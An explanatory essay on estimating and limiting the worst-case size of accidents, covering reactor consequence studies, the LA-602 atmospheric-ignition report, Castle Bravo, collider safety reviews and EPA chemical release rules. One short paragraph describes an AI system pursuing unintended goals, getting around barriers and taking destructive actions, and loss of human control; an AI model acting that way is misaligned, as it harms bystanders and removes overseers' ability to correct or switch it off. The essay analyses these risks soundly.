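# Limiting the scale of accidents from advanced technologies in advance

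## What it means to limit an accident before it happens

Limiting the scale of an accident in advance means working out the most harm that one failure of a technology could do, and then reducing it, before any such failure has happened. People have tried this for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, stores of explosives, laboratories that handle dangerous viruses and, more recently, AI systems. A single failure in any of these can hurt large numbers of people who never used the technology.

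An early attempt to estimate the size of an accident in advance came in 1957, when the US Congress was deciding whether the government should insure privately owned reactors and wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be. No power reactor had yet had a large one. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, gave the problem to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, calculated what the worst accidents at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat would do to people and property. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the historian Thomas Wellock (2021), it estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage if a reactor lost its cooling, emergency cooling and containment together. The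 AEC thought such an accident exceedingly unlikely, but admitted that nobody knew, or ever would know, exactly how unlikely. This raises the questions of what anyone can say about the size of an accident that has never happened, and how far others should trust it.

### Severity and probability

A severity limit is a stated maximum for the harm one accident can do, regardless of how likely the accident is. Someone who carries twenty pounds in a wallet cannot lose more than that to a pickpocket, however careless they are. If they carried their life savings instead, guarding the pocket all day would probably prevent a theft, but a single theft could still take all of it.

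The probability of an accident can be much harder to estimate than its severity. In 1964 Congress asked for an update of WASH-740, and this time the AEC tried to estimate probabilities too. According to Wellock, one contractor had so little operating data that it could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that allows two a year. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, gave figures between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶, a range spanning a factor of a hundred million. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless. The estimated severity of the worst accident also increased in the update, but for the easily understood reason that reactors had become larger and held more radioactive material.

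Severity alone cannot settle whether to build something, since almost any machine looks dangerous if the analyst assumes enough bad luck. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed in 1967 plotting the probability of each possible accident against the size of its radioactive release, and accepting only designs that stayed under a set line. Farmer believed that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to require that large accidents be even less likely. Possible errors in probability estimates are another reason to treat large accidents differently. A certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives both have an expected loss of one death. But if the one-in-a-million estimate is a thousand times too low, the expected loss is a thousand deaths. A severity limit gives some protection against such errors.

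### Unconditional and conditional limits

An unconditional limit on an accident follows from physical law or from the amount of material present. If somebody knocks over a ten-litre bucket in an upstairs flat, no more than ten litres can go through the neighbour's ceiling, whatever else goes wrong. A conditional limit holds only while some barrier, rule or assumption holds. A leaking washing machine may spill only about ten litres if the valve on its water supply closes, but if the valve sticks, the water runs until someone comes home.

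People can easily overlook the conditions on which a limit to an accident's severity depends. Until 1966, American reactor engineers relied on the containment building, the sealed shell around a reactor, to keep radioactivity in whatever happened inside. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for many years, recalled the belief that "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero" (quoted by Wellock). Then experts reviewing two large new plants, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a melted core of that size might have enough energy to get through the reactor vessel and breach the building. The belief had depended on an assumption about the core that did not hold for larger reactors. The industry's safety claim then became one about probability rather than severity. Weinberg wrote that the industry now had to argue that a severe accident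 was possible but very improbable.

Conditional limits are still useful, and for many technologies they are the only kind available. Anyone who cites the number has to state the condition too.

### The working vocabulary

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines an accident as any unintended event, including operator mistakes and equipment failures, whose actual or potential consequences matter for safety. This covers both recklessness and bad luck, but not deliberate attacks. The definition doesn't depend on blame, which helps because people disagree about whether the word implies it. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online essay about how to classify existential risks from AI, Seb Farquhar took "accident" to imply that nobody was negligent, while Rohin Shah thought it sounded more like ascribing blame.

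The worst case is the largest loss that any combination of failures could produce. Analysts can nearly always think of one more thing to go wrong, so in practice they plan for a milder case, the maximum credible accident, which is the worst accident they consider plausible enough to prepare for. That judgment can change as safety systems improve. After the discovery of 1966, an AEC task force endorsed making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer count as credible. An industry body, the Atomic Industrial Forum, went further and called research into extreme accidents unnecessary, since "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Better cooling makes a meltdown less likely but doesn't reduce the amount of radioactive material in the core, so the maximum credible accident became smaller while the worst case stayed the same.

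A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events that its builders must make it able to withstand. According to *Design-basis accident*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the plant must come through such an accident with everything that protects public health and safety still in place. This requirement does not cover events beyond the design basis, and in those events conditions can worsen very quickly. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima in Japan came over the plant's seawall. A wave slightly higher than a seawall can flood a site that a slightly lower wave would have left with little damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this a cliff edge effect, in which a small change in one input abruptly puts a plant into a severely abnormal state.

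Containment is a barrier that keeps a hazard from spreading after a failure has begun. Decentralisation means dividing a system or stock into parts, so that one failure reaches only some of them. Both make an accident smaller. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same safety job, and it mostly changes the probability of an accident. A second pump makes cooling more likely to continue, but if both pumps stop, the accident is as large as it would have been if there had been only one pump and it had stopped.

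The AEC and General Electric argued over this difference in the 1960s. The company wanted looser containment requirements in exchange for more redundant emergency cooling. Clifford Beck, a technical adviser at the AEC, replied that the company had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Beck's view resembles what the IAEA now calls defence in depth, which has five levels. The first three are meant to prevent faults, catch them early and protect the core. The fourth is meant to keep a severe accident from causing a large release, and the fifth to reduce the harm from any release that still occurs.

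A critical capability is the ability to operate something on which many lives depend, such as a power grid, a payment system, a weapon or a pathogen laboratory. The failure of a small part of such a system can cause great damage. For example, a wrong line in a grid's control software can cause a widespread blackout, even though the software contains no dangerous material.

### Four kinds of hazard

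An accident involving a fixed stock, such as a tank of chlorine, a shipload of explosives or the radioactive material in a reactor, can release no more than the stock contains. Engineers call the amount held in one place the inventory. Halving the inventory halves the most that can escape, so this kind of hazard is the easiest to quantify.

In connected systems such as power grids and payment networks, failures can spread from one part to another. When one part stops, its load shifts to its neighbours, and they can stop too. The failure ends where the connections end, or where some part has enough spare capacity to take the extra load. Otherwise, it can spread through the whole network and affect everyone who depends on it.

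Because viruses and computer worms multiply, the amount that first escapes matters little. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, quotes a hypothetical smallpox release in which each victim infects five or six others. If each infects five, a thousand cases lead to more than a million new ones in the fifth round of infection. Starting with a hundred cases delays that by one round. Growth stops when each case produces, on average, fewer than one new case, whether because of immunity, quarantine or a shortage of people left to infect.

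Then there are hazards that act on their own aims. An AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend may find a way around a barrier, which chlorine will never do except by chance. The Future of Humanity Institute warned that very capable systems might take destructive actions simply because these lay on some unforeseen path to finishing a task. The harm stops growing if the system lacks the access or the ability to do more, or if people can still correct it or switch it off. (Loss of control is the situation in which they no longer reliably can.)

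Real accidents can mix these. A reactor core is a fixed stock, but its pumps may draw their power from a grid.

### Who gets hurt, and who has a reason to fix it

Ben Garfinkel, who was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has given a reason to worry less about accidents. The institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes him as a supporter of AI safety work who thinks the classic arguments for it, which often rest on AI accidents, have had too little scrutiny.

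He argues that an unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its accidents mainly harm people who are not using it. People fly only if the benefit outweighs the risk, so those who fly are better off on average, even though some of them die, and aeroplanes do not make the world worse. A bridge that collapses also mostly kills the people using it, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory mostly harms people outside the laboratory.

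Garfinkel also argues that the harm to bystanders should shrink over time, because people are less inclined to develop or use a technology the more unsafe it is, and because making it safer is largely an engineering problem that everyone has some reason to solve. The exception is an early accident so bad that nobody is left to fix the technology. He worries more about technologies that do great harm even when they work perfectly.

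The point about users seems right to the extent that users know the risk. The claim about time is shakier, and a critic disputed it with a Cold War example. The United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air, and its officials explicitly weighed the risk of accidents against military strength when deciding how many to fly. Several crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had an obvious interest in safer arrangements, but it could not develop a substitute for the bombers, and the United States violated the nuclear-free zone that Denmark had declared. The critic granted that missiles and submarines eventually replaced the flights. There was time for this because none of the accidents had been fatal to the United States. The critic also doubted that the problem was mostly engineering, since so much depends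 on maintenance, checklists, organisational culture and, for nuclear weapons, arms control.

Garfinkel agreed that states and companies sometimes have reason to use dangerously unsafe technologies, but thought this required an unusual combination of conditions. Each unit of the technology must give its user a large benefit at little personal risk while seriously endangering others, and the technology must become safer only slowly. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions. A country that fears invasion will accept great risk to deter one, and much of the danger comes from leaders making bad decisions at short notice, which better engineering does little to prevent. Garfinkel could most easily imagine AI accidents making the world permanently worse if the AI resembled such a weapon. He found this much harder to imagine if the harm came gradually from ordinary uses.

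The history of civilian reactors suggests that the conditions are less unusual than that. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes companies that at first behaved much as Garfinkel would predict. Private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor, and a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on the Dresden plant without a government scheme. Congress then added $500 million, a figure that Senator Clinton Anderson had chosen "rather arbitrarily", and could vote more later. The law set an amount for compensation but did not limit the size of an accident. The combined cover was 8% of WASH-740's highest figure for property damage. The law also removed one of the companies' reasons to hold back. Competition was again part of the background, as a member of the AEC had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power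 race" with the Soviet Union.

The Future of Humanity Institute gave a more general reason for doubt. Protection against a global catastrophe benefits everybody, whoever pays for it, so markets supply too little. Garfinkel's gradual repair also depends on learning by trial and error, which people may not get to do with unprecedented risks.

### The order of work

If the first bad accident may be too large to learn from, its size has to be limited in advance. The first step is to find out whether physical law, or the amount of material present, rules out losses above some size. If so, analysts can calculate the worst loss. If not, they have to estimate it from past accidents or from models, with a much wider margin of error. It makes sense to spend money on a smaller inventory, a barrier or a divided network only after this step, because without a figure for the worst loss nobody can tell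 how much a change has reduced it. Somebody then has to test the limit by looking for the circumstances in which it would fail, and test it again whenever the technology grows, as reactors had grown by 1966.

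## Asking whether nature sets a ceiling

Physicists have argued that certain catastrophes cannot happen because the runaway process would lose energy faster than it produced it, and so would stop no matter what started it. A damp log goes out soon after someone takes the match away for the same reason, since each burning part gives off too little heat to dry and light the part beside it. This is the strongest kind of unconditional limit because it holds even if all the safety equipment and every operator fail, but the physicists may have made a mistake in their argument.

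### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air react too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the wartime bomb project's theoretical division, worked through the problem. He recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

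Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in 1946, a year after the first explosions, in Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared the energy that a heated patch of air would gain from reactions between nitrogen nuclei with the energy it would lose as radiation. Electrons give off this radiation after taking energy from the hot nuclei. Air is so transparent to it that most of it escapes without heating the next layer. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the bomb makes the air.

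Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one calculation they assumed that every collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, and the losses still exceeded the gains. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. The reaction fades if this factor is above one. The factor shrank as the assumed temperature rose, and at around a hundred billion degrees it was below three.

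They had two reasons not to worry much about that. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints in part. In a fireball that large, the escaping light would also collide with hot electrons and carry away still more energy. The physicists considered other reactions too, including some involving hydrogen in steam clouds from the oceans, and judged them less dangerous.

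The report is less confident on its last page. It accepts that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, though it treats this as a distant possibility. It says that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments make further work "highly desirable". It also warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The report set a limit on one way a bomb could do harm and did not claim to limit the harm overall.

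Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, returned to the question in 1979 and concluded that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need about twenty times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start the reaction.

People close to the project still disagreed about how certain the answer was. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton would apparently have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, but calculation had put it slightly lower. Horgan gives Compton's figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that nobody could derive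 such a figure from LA-602, which contains no estimate of probability. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

### The reaction that the designers left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons but got 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They were counting on lithium-6, which made up only 40% of the lithium in the fuel, and had left the contribution of the rest, lithium-7, out of their calculation. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains that neutrons in the explosion turned the lithium-7 into tritium, which fuses very energetically.

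Fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) puts the number of islanders who received too much radiation at about 665. Fallout also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high and understood the underlying physics. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classifies their mistake as a failure of the model, meaning the simplified description of the explosion to which they applied their theory. It distinguishes this from a failure of theory, such as Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, made before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. An argument can also fail because of a calculation error.

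Castle Bravo shows how much a missing reaction can matter. Its yield was at least two and a half times the prediction, and an error of that size would use up most or all of a safety factor below three. The test does not show that LA-602 was wrong, because the bomb's designers were making a best estimate, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for an upper limit and exaggerated the danger on purpose. Without those exaggerated assumptions, LA-602 would have had little room for an error like Castle Bravo's.

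### What cosmic rays have already tried

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had produced WASH-740 four decades earlier, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collision could make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it consumed the planet. Another worry was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, in which case a violent enough collision could start a collapse that would spread at the speed of light. A third was that the machine might make a black hole.

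The physics here was too uncertain for a calculation like the one in LA-602. Physicists relied instead on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. They argued that if such collisions could start a catastrophe, they would have started one already.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives the arithmetic for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary target needs an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a collision in the LHC. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays at least that energetic strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than 3 × 10²² impacts. About 10¹⁷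 collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their working lives, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together have been through about 10³¹.

This argument has a gap. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so anything they create may be almost stationary. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates carries its momentum onwards at close to the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could slow down and start absorbing them, but a slow one might survive. The Moon could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray impacts unharmed even if the collider were dangerous.

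In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz looked for natural collisions that leave slow products. Two cosmic rays sometimes meet nearly head-on in space. A strangelet from such a collision would drift to a halt in the thin gas between the stars, and some of that gas later collapses into new stars. A star with a dangerous strangelet inside it would end in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and can explain them in other ways. From this the three physicists calculated that each RHIC collision had less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. At 20 billion collisions a year, the annual risk was below two in a billion.

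Brookhaven's own review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, put more weight on theory. It listed four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous, and gave reasons to doubt each: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small pieces would have to last long enough, collisions would have to be able to make them, and their charge would have to be negative. The reviewers also used evidence from the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei in the surface about 10²⁸ times. They conceded that this evidence would not apply if strangelets formed only in collisions between gold nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest. They thought those assumptions unreasonable, and wrote that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

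They had a much stronger bound for the collapse of empty space, because a spreading bubble would be just as destructive if it started in a moving collision. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹. They put the chance that any of these would start a collapse at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, searched for ways the strangelet bounds might fail. The lunar bound holds only if iron is a fair substitute for gold. If it is not, too few heavy nuclei have collided on the Moon to give any bound, whatever the speed of the products. The supernova bound holds only if strangelets survive in space until a star forms. A strangelet that lasted a second or a year would decay long before then, but one made on Earth would still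 have time to do damage. Kent did not claim that either failure was likely. In ordinary research, a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true is hardly worth pursuing, but Kent argued that here even a one-in-a-million chance of error matters.

### The 2008 review

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal study of how courts might handle experiments with uncertain risks, describes how the safety case for black holes had changed several times by 2008. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned whether black holes evaporate, and CERN commissioned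 new work.

The review by Ellis and colleagues therefore also considers the case in which black holes do not evaporate. An electrically charged black hole would slow down inside the Earth or the Sun even if it arrived at great speed. If such objects were dangerous, the Earth and the Sun would no longer exist. A neutral one might fly straight through, which raises the slow-product problem again. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. If there are five or six dimensions of space and time, a captured black hole would have destroyed these stars in much less time than their known ages. If there are seven or more, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would be safe for billions of years.

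RHIC had started running in the meantime, so the reviewers could use its measurements to assess the risk from strangelets. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron nuclei in size, had followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei. This supports the assumption about iron that Kent had questioned. The collisions were also very hot, and the reviewers compared making a strangelet in one to making an ice cube in a furnace.

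This argument is better than the first version because it covers the slow products, using evidence from stars that could have captured fast ones. It still depends on a model of how a black hole grows. The people who checked it were not very independent. Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the study that the black-hole section is based on. Johnson quotes John Ellis, another author, calling such reviews "a foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation. Johnson accepts that disinterested experts would have been hard to find, since about half the world's particle physicists use CERN.

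### How small a risk is small enough?

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a bound of two in a billion per year, added up over 500 million years, allows for near-certain destruction.

Kent's wider criticism was that the published bounds were too weak to count as evidence of safety. The supernova bound put the risk over RHIC's planned ten years at 2 × 10⁻⁸ at most, which means up to 120 expected deaths in a world population of six billion. The most cautious lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, means up to 60,000. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues described a bound ten times weaker still as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, and stopped offering any view on what level of risk was acceptable.

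These figures are upper bounds on the risk, and the true risk could be zero. The evidence behind them cannot show that the risk is much lower, though it may well be. Kent tests a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that large. Hardly anyone would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so in Kent's view the bound alone cannot justify this experiment.

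Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for disposing of solid nuclear waste. For accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people, operators had to keep reducing the risk to those most exposed until it was below one in a million per year. Killing everyone on Earth is about a billion times worse than killing five or six people, which suggests a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The supernova bound was some two million times weaker than that. Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter.

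Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A more serious objection is that Kent counts the possible harms of research but leaves out its benefits. Kent partly accepted this, but replied that benefits can make a risk worth taking without making it negligible. Kent seems to be right that the bounds were not enough by themselves. However, Brookhaven's reviewers had relied mainly on theoretical arguments, which Kent deliberately did not assess.

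CERN drew a different lesson from the dispute. According to Johnson, its physicists avoided giving probabilities for the LHC, and its chief science officer said in 2007 that officials had been told to describe the probability of disaster as zero.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A probability of zero does not settle the matter either, because the argument for it may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in only two ways: with a sound argument or with an unsound one. The probability of the first is the chance that the argument is sound, P(A), multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, which mathematicians write as P(X|A). The second works in the same way. Adding them gives the total:

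P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X|A). Suppose that it gives one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Reducing the report's figure from one in a billion to zero would make almost no difference. (Mathematical guarantees for AI systems face the same problem.)

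The correction hardly matters for everyday risks. If the estimated chance of an event is 10%, a flaw of this size changes it to something like 10.001%. But the correction does matter when the calculated probability is tiny and the harm would be enormous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) offers the rule of thumb for such cases that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

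Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of error overall. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that its safety case had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it was, since nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

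A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, adding the second argument cuts the risk of catastrophe from flawed arguments from one in a million to one in a billion. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that both rest on the same mistaken assumption, that risk cannot fall below one in ten million, however carefully people check everything else.

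The safety arguments in the black-hole case depend on each other in a helpful way. A black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so if that physics is wrong and black holes do not evaporate, they probably stay charged as well. Charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the planet's survival is good evidence of safety if the first argument fails. Ord and colleagues praise this layered argument. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and splitting the assessment between one team that tries to judge the risk objectively and another that tries to show that the danger is real.

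The obvious objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. A flawed safety argument does not make the machine dangerous, any more than a misprint in a bridge's plans makes the bridge fall down. With the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, the answer depends almost entirely on this guess:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
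|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in ten | about 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues concede that there is very little basis for choosing a value. They instead use the formula in reverse to find how low the value would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone who relies on so low a figure should have to justify it.

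Critics also worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, because there is no plausible way for either act to cause a catastrophe. A collider is different because physicists have described how it might do harm, though they think the description is almost certainly false.

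Someone can base the guess partly on the kind of flaw they have in mind. If LA-602 had contained an arithmetic error, the atmosphere would probably still have been as hard to ignite as the report concluded. An overlooked reaction that released a lot of energy, like the one at Bikini, could have made ignition much easier.

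## Calculating the worst release from a known stock

Where physical law does not rule out a disaster, the amount of hazardous material on a site can still limit one. Analysts start from the inventory and work forwards to the number of people hurt. They estimate what fraction of the inventory would escape, and how fast, which gives the source term. Then they model how wind or water would carry and dilute the material, count the people in its path, and estimate the harm from each dose:

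dose at a place = inventory × fraction released × dose there per unit released

deaths = the sum, over all places, of people there × chance of death at that dose

The inventory is usually the only one of these numbers that anyone can look up. The others depend on assumptions about the accident, the weather and the human body.

The last step matters a great deal for radiation. A dose of about four sieverts kills roughly half of the people who receive it without treatment, while a dose well below one sievert kills almost nobody within weeks. For cancer, analysts usually assume that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, by about 5% per sievert. If 1,000 people receive four sieverts each and get no treatment, about 500 die within weeks. If the same total dose is spread evenly over 400,000 people, each gets a hundredth of a sievert and nobody dies soon, but about 200 die of cancer over the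 following decades. Halving a release therefore halves the estimated cancer deaths, but it may prevent all the early deaths.

### The US chemical rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to calculate a worst-case release. The calculation uses the largest amount held in any single vessel or pipe. If the chemical is a toxic gas, the company must assume that the whole amount escapes within ten minutes (40 CFR 68.25, as reproduced by CustomsMobile). The company must normally also assume a wind of only 1.5 metres per second and stable air, which mixes so little that the cloud stays concentrated over a long distance.

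EPA lets companies count only passive safeguards, which work without power, machinery or a person, such as a wall around a tank. A sprinkler doesn't count, since the accident might disable it. For a gas kept liquid by refrigeration, a company may treat the spill as a liquid if a wall would hold it in a pool more than a centimetre deep. Otherwise, the company has to assume that the whole spill turns to gas in ten minutes.

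In an example with invented numbers, a waterworks keeps ten one-tonne cylinders of chlorine. The rule's worst case is that one cylinder empties at 100 kilograms a minute. A computer model predicts dangerous concentrations up to three kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about 28 square kilometres and, at 500 people per square kilometre, contains about 14,000 people. The company reports all 14,000 because the wind could blow in any direction. A single cloud might cover a twentieth of the circle and reach about 700 people. The rule does not require an estimate of deaths. To make one, the company would have to work out the dose along the cloud's path. If 100 of the 700 people were close enough to have a one-in-five chance of dying, the estimate would be 20 deaths.

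This calculation leaves out the other nine cylinders. EPA's *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated* tells companies not to add vessels together even when a pipe with a closed valve joins them. EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* says that companies' models don't have to consider how one failing vessel might affect the next. But a fire could burst all ten cylinders and release ten times the official worst case. EPA has asked whether the rule should count groups of small vessels together, and the consultancy Primatech notes that the agency listed numerous incidents involving such groups.

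EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that a company may also rely on its own limit on how much it stores. If a tank can hold 50 tonnes but the company's procedures allow only 30, the worst case is 30. That limit holds only if nobody overfills the tank. The rule assumes a fast release in bad weather, but it also assumes that only one vessel fails and that workers follow the storage limit. The results are still useful for comparing sites because every company has to make the same assumptions.

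The single-vessel method was still in the regulation in February 2026, when EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to undo parts of a 2024 expansion of the agency's chemical accident rules. The proposal would change the provisions on analysing safer technologies, among others. The comment period had closed by August, when the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

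### Why the reactor estimates differ so much

Between 1957 and 2012, American analysts made this calculation for reactors several times, and their estimates of early deaths ranged from about zero to 100,000. The AEC did not publish Brookhaven's 1964–65 revision of WASH-740, and the working papers came out only in 1973. Sandia National Laboratories produced the next study in the table for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work. That study is usually called CRAC-II, after its computer program. The NRC followed it with NUREG-1150, which covered five plants, and then with the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which began with two.

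| Study | Assumed release | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 (1957) | Half the radioactive fission products from a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat | Up to 3,400 |
| Revision (1964–65) | A comparable failure at a reactor of about 3,200 megawatts | Up to 45,000 |
| CRAC-II (1982) | 67% of the caesium and 45% of the iodine, starting within two hours | Up to 100,000 early deaths, at the Salem plant in New Jersey |
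| NUREG-1150 (1990) | Many different releases, weighted by probability | At the Surry plant in Virginia, about 0.000002 early deaths and 0.005 cancer deaths per year |
| SOARCA (2012) | At most about 2% of the caesium, usually many hours into the accident | Essentially no early deaths, and a small cancer risk for each person nearby |

The reactor in the revision of WASH-740 was about six times as powerful as the one in the original, but the estimated number of deaths was thirteen times as high. Deaths can grow faster than the release because a larger release raises the dose above the lethal level in places where it would otherwise have been just below.

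The number of deaths calculated in CRAC-II depended heavily on the weather. The highest figures come from rare cases in which the wind blows towards a city and rain washes the radioactive material onto the people there. For the same release at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the model gave about 72,000 early deaths in the worst weather and about 90 on average across weather conditions. A severity limit requires the worst-case figure, while a comparison with other everyday risks requires something like the average, so neither figure is much use unless it is labelled.

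NUREG-1150 also averaged over accidents, including the many in which the containment holds. Its figures are so small partly because they are deaths per year of operation, and most years have no accident. The study put the chance of an accident that damages the core at Surry, leaving out fires and earthquakes, at about one in 25,000 per year. Dividing the deaths per year by this chance gives about 0.05 early deaths and 125 cancer deaths per accident. An average like that gives very little information about the worst case. Early deaths would also average 0.05 if one accident in 10,000 killed 500 people early and the rest killed nobody early.

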